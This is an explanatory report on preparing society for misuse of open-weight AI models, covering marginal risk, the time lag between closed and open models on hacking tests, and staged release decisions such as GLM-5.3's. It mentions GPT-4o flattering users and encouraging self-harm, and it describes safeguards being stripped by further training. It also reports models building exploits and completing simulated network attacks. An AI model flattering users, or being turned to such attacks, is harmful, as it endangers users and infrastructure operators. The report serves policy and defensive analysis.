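# Preparing Defenders for the Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models

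## What open-weight release is and what preparing for misuse means

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are available only through a service that the developer or a partner runs, like a chatbot or an interface (API) that other programs send requests to.

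People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds everything else or the licence forbids some uses. Licences are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

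The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code. The important distinction here is between the first four levels and the last three, where the weights are available for download.

### What a developer gives up on release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published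 a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have withdrawn the copies they had already downloaded.

Hosting sites can still delete a model, which puts off casual users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists halting downloads among the measures that slow a model's spread. But a motivated person can get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it. Even limited release can fail in this way. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, from March 2023, as a case where restrictions on who could have the weights did not hold.

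The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. The operator of a closed model can check the requests it receives for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts behind them. A downloaded model may run on a personal computer, on rented cloud machines or on a specialised model-hosting service. Only the specialised host routinely knows which model its customers are using, so a developer can sometimes arrange monitoring there, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Users can avoid that monitoring by running the model on their own computers.

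The operator of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, whereas a correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. Products built on the old version keep its flaws until the companies that made them switch to the corrected one. People with the weights can also remove the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from helping with harm.

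A developer cannot reverse these losses by closing a model after publishing it, though it can still publish a closed model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk.

The controls on closed models can fail. Users trick the models into answering harmful requests, and thieves could steal the weights. Monitoring also works only where misuse looks different from legitimate use. A request to find flaws in software may come from its maintainer or from someone who intends to break into it, and the text may be identical. So the fair comparison is between an open-weight release and a closed service with imperfect controls.

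### Where preparation can act

After an open-weight release, most further reduction in harm has to come from outside the model. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They compare it with adapting to climate change, which is a separate task from cutting emissions. They also give the example of speed limits and safety campaigns, which helped reduce pedestrian deaths in the United Kingdom without taking cars off the road.

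Their framework divides the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm. If the attempt succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which then leads to wider impact. Each kind of intervention acts just before one of the steps. The table applies the framework to one of the paper's examples, in which a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

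| Step | In the cyberattack example | What can act just before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A developer builds a model that can find and exploit software flaws | Not building the capability, or making the model refuse such requests |
| Spread | The model becomes available to small non-state groups | Staged release (access for successively larger groups), or access only through a monitored service |
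| Harmful use | A group uses the model to attack a power grid | Avoidance: agreements to track and prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders |
| First harm | The grid goes down, or the attackers steal data | Defence: AI tools that find and fix flaws, networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Wider impact | Deaths, economic damage, a threat to national security | Remedy: backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, compensation |

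Avoidance makes a harmful act harder to carry out or makes the consequences worse for the person who commits it. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds. For example, if an attack takes down the power grid, a hospital can run on a generator, and engineers who have practised a restart can restore power sooner.

The boundaries between the categories are a little loose. Prison sentences come after an attack, yet Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as avoidance because the threat of punishment deters people before they act. They also count detecting intruders as avoidance, although an intruder inside the network has arguably already begun the attack. The classification depends largely on which event is treated as the first harm, and they advise choosing that event before sorting the measures. They say their examples illustrate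 a way of thinking and make no claim about the merits of any particular measure. The framework can help a planner notice that a category has no measures in it, but not decide which category to fund.

Publishing a model's weights permanently settles the second step of the chain and leaves little that anyone can do at the first two. Protection then depends mainly on measures at the remaining three steps, which are not equally effective in every case. Bernardi and colleagues say small non-state groups may fear retaliation less than states do, so in the power-grid example the threat of prosecution probably helps less than patched software and a working generator.

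Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm done with AI. It includes response capacity, which is the people, tools, plans and money available to detect an attack, limit it and recover. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly, for the capacity to keep adapting, which they describe as a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they worked. A country that is well defended against last year's models can still lack this capacity if it is slow to notice what new models can do. Bernardi and colleagues add that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

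### Marginal risk

Whether a release is dangerous depends on what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. An open-weight model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little, however alarming the facts. Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six parts:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
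2. Establish the existing risk, without open-weight models.
3. Establish the existing defences, technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond that baseline.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third and fifth parts, existing defences and ease of defending, tie marginal risk to preparation. Existing defences such as email filters already catch many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a model wrote them, so a model that writes such messages may add less risk than its output suggests. Ease of defending is how easily people could build new defences or change current ones, possibly using open-weight models. On this view, the risk of a release depends partly on how well society can defend itself, so better defences can lower the risk without any change to the model.

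Kapoor and colleagues applied the scheme to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. That did not make the six studies wrong, but none of them could show an increase in risk by itself. Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers can use to break a program's security), because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made of real people without their consent. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but open-weight models let people without any skill produce images of a specific person on a laptop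 or even a phone. Containing the models was generally not feasible, but acting against the distribution of the images, and of models tailored to make them, was more promising.

The low rating for cyberattacks dates from February 2024 and rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, 2026) has reported a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The finding does not establish how many of those attacks would have failed with other tools, which is needed to estimate marginal risk.

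A weakness of the concept is that it depends on the choice of baseline, which more data on attacks can't settle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that analysts may compare a new model with a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world that also includes whatever competitors are about to release. If every company uses the last baseline and expects its competitors to be reckless, each can justify being reckless too. The paper also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

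A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a rise in total risk. Suppose ten successive models each raise the risk of some attack by 5 per cent over the one before. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise the risk by about 63 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" pattern. Marginal risk is a sound way to assess what one release changes, but someone also has to track the total. Assessing marginal risk also doesn't settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their scheme has no means of weighing added risk against added benefit, and that it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

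### Using open-weight models for defence, and preparing for misuse

Writers on the subject often conflate the claim that defenders should use open-weight models with the claim that society should prepare for the misuse of such models by whatever means work. The two claims need separate evidence.

The reasons for using open-weight models are largely practical. A hospital or a power company can run one on hardware it controls (self-hosting), adapt it to its own systems and keep confidential data on the premises. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) adds that providers cannot change or withdraw such a model once it is in use. Because release is irreversible, a security team can rely on keeping its copy, just as an attacker can.

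Many measures that prepare defenders for misuse don't involve open-weight models, and often they don't involve AI. Bengio and colleagues list multi-factor authentication, offline backups, vaccine stockpiles and screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures also protect against attackers who use a closed model, a stolen model or no model at all. Defenders who do use AI can use a closed model. For example, Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview out of general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

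Whether open-weight models help defenders is a separate question from whether defenders are prepared for their misuse. A security team that uses an open-weight model to find flaws has evidence that the model is useful, but little evidence about whether other organisations could withstand an attacker who has it. Likewise, having excellent backups gives a country no particular reason to want more open-weight releases. The two questions are connected when a model is published to help defenders, because publication also makes it available to attackers. In the terms of Bernardi and colleagues, the release changes how far a capability spreads, which adaptation is supposed to take as given. The release's defensive value therefore has to be assessed together with the risk it adds.

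### The claim under test

Bernardi and colleagues argue that without adaptation, the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from open-weight models is to restrict openness, and that adaptation offers a better prospect of keeping the benefits while reducing the harm. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, turn this into a threshold rule, under which a release becomes unacceptable when it creates more exposure than society can absorb. Exposure depends on the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse them and the settings in which the model runs. Whether a model is acceptable to release therefore also depends on how resilient the receiving society is at the time. Z.ai publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in a rule that allows their release, though the rule can also count against a release.

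Preparing for misuse is difficult because released weights reach every society on the same day, including countries and organisations with no security staff or backups. Even the best-prepared government cannot make a release acceptable on their behalf. Defences also help only if they are in place before capable attackers have the model, and the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, may be short.

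The remaining claim is that, for some models whose open release would otherwise do unacceptable harm, preparation can reduce the expected harm enough to make release acceptable. This would be false if the measures failed against real attackers, arrived too late, or reached only organisations that were already well protected. It could hold for software, where defenders can repair the flaw itself, but not for pathogens or abuse images.

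## How long defenders have before a capability becomes freely available

The adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes freely available. For hacking, most estimates from 2026 put it at four to seven months. People who worry about misuse disagree about whether governments should use that time to prepare or try to stop the capability from spreading at all.

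### Permanent restriction or a temporary head start

AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and advocates of nonproliferation, which means stopping the spread of dangerous models, argue that it could eventually make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. They argue that some people will try, that society can't reliably stop them today, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that the only safe course is to keep those people from getting such models.

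Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for nonproliferation in a paper that Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls an unusually clear version of the case. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that make models less useful to attackers, all to keep such models from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely. The paper addresses rivalry between great powers separately. The case for nonproliferation is strongest where one attack would be catastrophic, because a defence that stops nearly every attempt may not be enough.

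Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of this argument but not its conclusion. She objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. She says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a few enormous clusters, but to keep everybody below a fixed level of hacking ability, it has to watch ever smaller machines with ever more owners.

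She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. The UK AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are the costs of running the models, while Toner's argument is mostly about the cost of training them. However, an attacker who downloads a model pays only to run it.

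Toner also criticises open-source advocates who argue that restriction won't work but go no further, since that does nothing to reduce the danger. She wants governments and companies to use the lag between the best models and freely available ones to prepare. They could help infrastructure operators rework their security, build the abilities of the best models into widely used defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. She presents these as rough ideas and says she is not a cybersecurity expert.

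She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can better forecast which capabilities are coming so that preparation starts earlier. In biology, she judged that the buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

Toner thinks defenders can in some cases stay ahead by using the newest model against attackers who have an older one, but that this is only one part of the strategy. Some people argue that it will always keep defenders ahead, but a better model protects a hospital, for example, only after someone has deployed it there.

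The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports delaying open releases, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. They still disagree about whether permanent denial is feasible. I think Toner is right that it isn't for hacking, because open-weight models now follow closed ones so closely. But she acknowledges that her alternative can fail too. If AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even with one threat at a time, the buffer may be too short, or infrastructure operators may be unable to change fast enough.

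She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. That would end the buffer without a new release. Tests by the security research firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, give one reason to take this warning seriously. With a budget of 2 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With 10 million tokens, it solved half of the tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but the owner of a downloaded model can also give it more tokens.

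In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI capability. That could give defenders some extra time, since criminals also need to learn new tools. But defenders such as hospitals and utilities are often slow to change as well.

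### How evaluators measure the gap

The usual method is to test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between their releases.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, with closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technical person without security training could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. The institute also tested the models in simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", which requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February on the short tasks, but in "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

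The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, uses a statistical method called item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking.

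The research group Epoch AI also builds an index of models' hacking ability. It says the index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, or working attacks that use software flaws. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and found a shorter lag, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

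Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, instead measured general ability by how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | What was tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
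| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | Open models | Hacking tasks, by human working time | 5.7 months |
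| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Best open models | General ability, by human working time | 4.4 months |

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests, so by its figures defenders now have less time than they did then.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because the tasks differ in length. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the simulated attack, and the UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. The institute gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Which lag matters more depends on the attacker. The shorter one is probably relevant for a skilled criminal who can do the planning and uses a model for the difficult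 parts of a job. Someone who wants the model to carry out the whole attack has to wait longer.

The lag is smallest on the day of an open release and grows with each new closed model until the next open release. It can grow suddenly, as in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute had seen. The institute based its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag on comparisons with earlier closed models, and cautioned that the estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

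The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint UK and US government tests of Moonshot AI's open-weight model, but does not estimate how many months it trails the leading models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The score gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to small, poorly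 defended companies than to banks.

Test scores can make the lag look shorter or longer than it is. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security firm Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of them, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the success. The model may do worse on software it has never seen, which would make the true lag longer than the scores suggest. But the UK AI Security Institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested. Attackers might make that effort, which would make the lag shorter.

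CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, and it included Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. That is the right way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But a criminal with an ordinary account can't use a closed model's full measured ability, so an equally capable open-weight model would give that person more new ability than one would expect from comparing the scores.

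The most recent evidence is mixed. In a test by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks, while Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, on the Russian-language site The Geek, reports that each attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3.

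Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing hacking-related data from its training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions, but it still beat its predecessor. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. In other areas the model is almost level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, as 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for Opus 5.5. A developer can apparently give defenders more time before one capability becomes freely available while leaving them little or none for others, although someone with the weights may be able to train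 some of the missing skill back in.

### What hardware adds

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised AI chips. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's 4.4-month lag is based on models running on somebody else's machines. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open-weight model trailed the closed leader by three points, the best one that fits on a single server by 10, and the best one that fits on a single chip by 23. An attacker who wants to run a model at home therefore has to wait considerably longer than four months.

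Many attackers won't insist on owning the hardware to run a model. They can rent it or pay a hosting company for each request, though the host may notice what they are doing. Smaller models can also be enough for some jobs. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model run time, and cost $20.40. The need for hardware gives defenders extra time mainly against attackers who have little money or want complete secrecy.

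### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. On 28 August, 143 days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, after holding the model back for two weeks of safety testing. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, dates the release to 4 September, which would make the interval 150 days.

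If GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview, the buffer for Mythos-level hacking ended that day. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but no obvious interest in showing that a cheaper rival is just as good.

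Other results point to a larger difference. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test. But GPT-6 Astra is a different and newer model than Mythos Preview, so this comparison doesn't establish how far GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is more direct evidence. Counting back from 28 August, it gives a date between late January and late February, well before Mythos Preview existed, which implies that GLM-5.3 was the weaker model. CAISI's estimate of four months gives a date in late April, about three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, which is compatible with the two models being roughly equal.

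I think the safest reading is that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into exploits but has not been shown to match it at whole attacks. If Barry is right and the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview would have been due in October or early November. It could also take longer, because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models. A defender planning in April could not have known which date to use and would have been wise to plan for the earliest. By late October there had been a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses as "Black October".

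### Subtracting the time defenders need

A defender has to recognise the threat, build a defence and deploy it. The time left over is the buffer minus the time these three steps take. The table uses the 143 days from the example above and invented times for three kinds of defender.

| Defender | Recognise | Build | Deploy | Total | Result after 143 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser maker with automatic updates | 14 days | 21 days | 14 days | 49 days | 94 days to spare |
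| Hospital group | 30 days | 30 days | 120 days | 180 days | 37 days late |
| Power company with old equipment | 30 days | 60 days | 365 days | 455 days | 312 days late |

With these numbers, whether the buffer lasts four months or seven matters only to the hospital group, which would finish about two months late with four and about a month early with seven. In either case, the browser maker would finish in time and the power company would be late.

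AI tools can shorten the building step. If they cut it to one day for everyone, the hospital group would be 8 days late, and a further two-week delay by the model's developer would give it enough time. The power company would still be more than eight months late because it spends nearly all of its time on deployment, which involves testing changes on equipment that can't simply be switched off and waiting for scheduled maintenance.

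A defender that is late can still be partly protected. If the power company replaced its equipment at a steady rate, it would have covered about 15 per cent by day 143, and it could start with the machines reachable from the internet. But closed models keep improving, and a company that needs 15 months for each round of changes will face new capabilities before it has dealt with the first. So it needs to start on protections that work against many kinds of attack, such as offline backups and separating control systems from the office network, before anyone has demonstrated what the next model can do.

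## Release decisions that give defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders more time by delaying the release of a model's weights, and it can let them use the model in the meantime. It then has to decide when to release the weights. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for making that decision, which Z.ai had already faced in August when it released GLM-5.3.

In 2024 people argued mostly about whether governments should restrict open weights at all. That July the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting them for the time being, but wanted the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Each release therefore remained the developer's choice. Özcan and colleagues object that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has established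 how to release a model safely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* recommends judging each model against current conditions and setting stricter terms for more advanced ones.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things, and the first three determine how much risk a release creates.

The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including the industry, local laws and any oversight. The provider of a closed model can impose the same conditions on every customer. Once a model's weights are published, one person may connect it to a hospital's records while another runs it at home.

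The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This includes accidents, but for misuse the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors whose money and computing power rival a model developer's. Publishing the weights gives the model to all of them at once, and they can help each other. For example, once a professional team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

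Enabling capability is what a model can contribute to an attack. Developers of open-weight models should measure it after trying to remove the safeguards, since a capable attacker will do the same. Developers can test a closed model with its filters on, so an open-weight model may count as dangerous at a level of ability that would be acceptable in a closed one.

The fourth consideration is societal resilience, which determines how much of this risk society can absorb. The framework's examples include teaching people to recognise misinformation, using AI to detect intruders, and having DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. Developers judge the four considerations together, without a formula, and place the model in one of three zones.

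| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that somebody has maliciously altered | Publishes the weights with documentation, follows basic safety practices and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Restricts or stages the release, for example by vetting users or offering the model only as a monitored service |
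| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable, for example in biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones the release until it has evaluated the model again |

If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, other people have to deal with the danger.

The yellow zone is harder to apply than the other two. Its restrictions stop working once the weights are public, so a developer should publish a yellow model in full only after it becomes green. That could happen if testing finds less risk than the developer feared, the safeguards become harder to remove, or defences improve. Tse and colleagues give little reason to rely on better safeguards, since a few steps of further training can often remove a model's refusals. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data more durable, but a developer can't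 do that in the last weeks before a release. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release without assigning it a zone or explaining what made full publication acceptable.

### Measuring resilience

A release criterion has to be one that a developer can fail. The framework lists what contributes to resilience but gives no units for measuring it and no minimum level. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, a US company that develops open-weight models, also makes release depend on whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready. It lists how to measure readiness as an open question.

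A government could measure some parts of resilience fairly easily, such as how quickly hospitals install urgent security fixes, how many have restored their systems from backups in a drill, and what share of DNA suppliers screen their orders. It is much harder to decide from these figures whether a model may be released. Last year's repair times depended on how many flaws were found that year, and a model that finds ten times as many could overwhelm the same staff. Good backups also can't compensate for unscreened DNA orders, so a single score for a country could hide a serious weakness.

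Developers could use a narrower test. Before publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws, a developer could run it on widely used software, report the results privately to the maintainers and count how many of the serious flaws they fix. This would show whether the danger from this particular model had shrunk during the delay, though not whether a hospital could recover from an attack. Somebody other than the developer should do the count, because the developer wants to publish.

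Thinking Machines describes one release decision in detail, and it hardly depended on resilience. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company tested them itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This marginal-risk argument works for a developer that is behind the leaders. Thinking Machines accepts that it will need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

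### Whose resilience counts

Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every society. A developer could assess resilience in its own country, across the world on average, or in the least prepared places. Assessing only its own country would ignore most of the people at risk. A world average is misleading because attackers choose their targets. If nine in ten hospitals could restore their systems within a day, criminals would target the remaining hospitals, even though the average would look excellent.

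Using the least prepared country as the standard would avoid that problem but would probably prevent the release of any model with serious hacking ability. The standard could also harm the country it was meant to protect. A hospital there may be unable to afford a closed model, or may need one adapted to a language that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues list lower cost and local adaptation among the benefits of open weights.

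A more workable rule would be to identify the organisations a model endangers most and ask whether protection will reach them before the weights are released. Automatic updates could protect users in rich and poor countries from a model that exploits browsers, but protection against a model that attacks old industrial equipment would often come too late, even in rich countries. The developer would also still be deciding on behalf of people who have no say under the framework.

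### Widening access in stages

Staged release is meant to solve a practical problem: defenders learn to deal with a model by using it, but each extension of access also lets in more potential attackers. Thinking Machines describes four kinds of access that a developer can give before publishing the weights:

- Defenders can run the model early, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems and fix them.
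- Vetted defenders can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, to build tools such as filters that recognise harmful requests.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings and find out how easily its safeguards come off.
- The public can use it through a monitored service, so that the developer can see what people try to do with it while it can still stop them.

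A developer that offers fine-tuning through a service keeps the weights on its own machines and can still block a user. But a malicious user can get more out of a model by fine-tuning it than by sending it ordinary requests. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it benefits commercially if other developers adopt this step.

The company says that evidence should decide whether a model moves to the next stage, so publication isn't automatic. It says a model too risky to publish today may become safe once defences improve. It also says that models must move through the stages quickly, because defenders gain little from studying a model that newer ones have overtaken. These aims can conflict. If repairs take a year and a model is obsolete after six months, a developer must either publish before the repairs are finished or hold the model until few people want it.

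### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. The model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. But a short wait between launching a model and publishing its weights was not new. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, 11 days later.

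Z.ai first offered access to a small group of launch partners. It invited organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply, according to a copy of its application form, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. Z.ai promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access for defensive work. Maintainers could ask for a GLM model to scan their code, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports.

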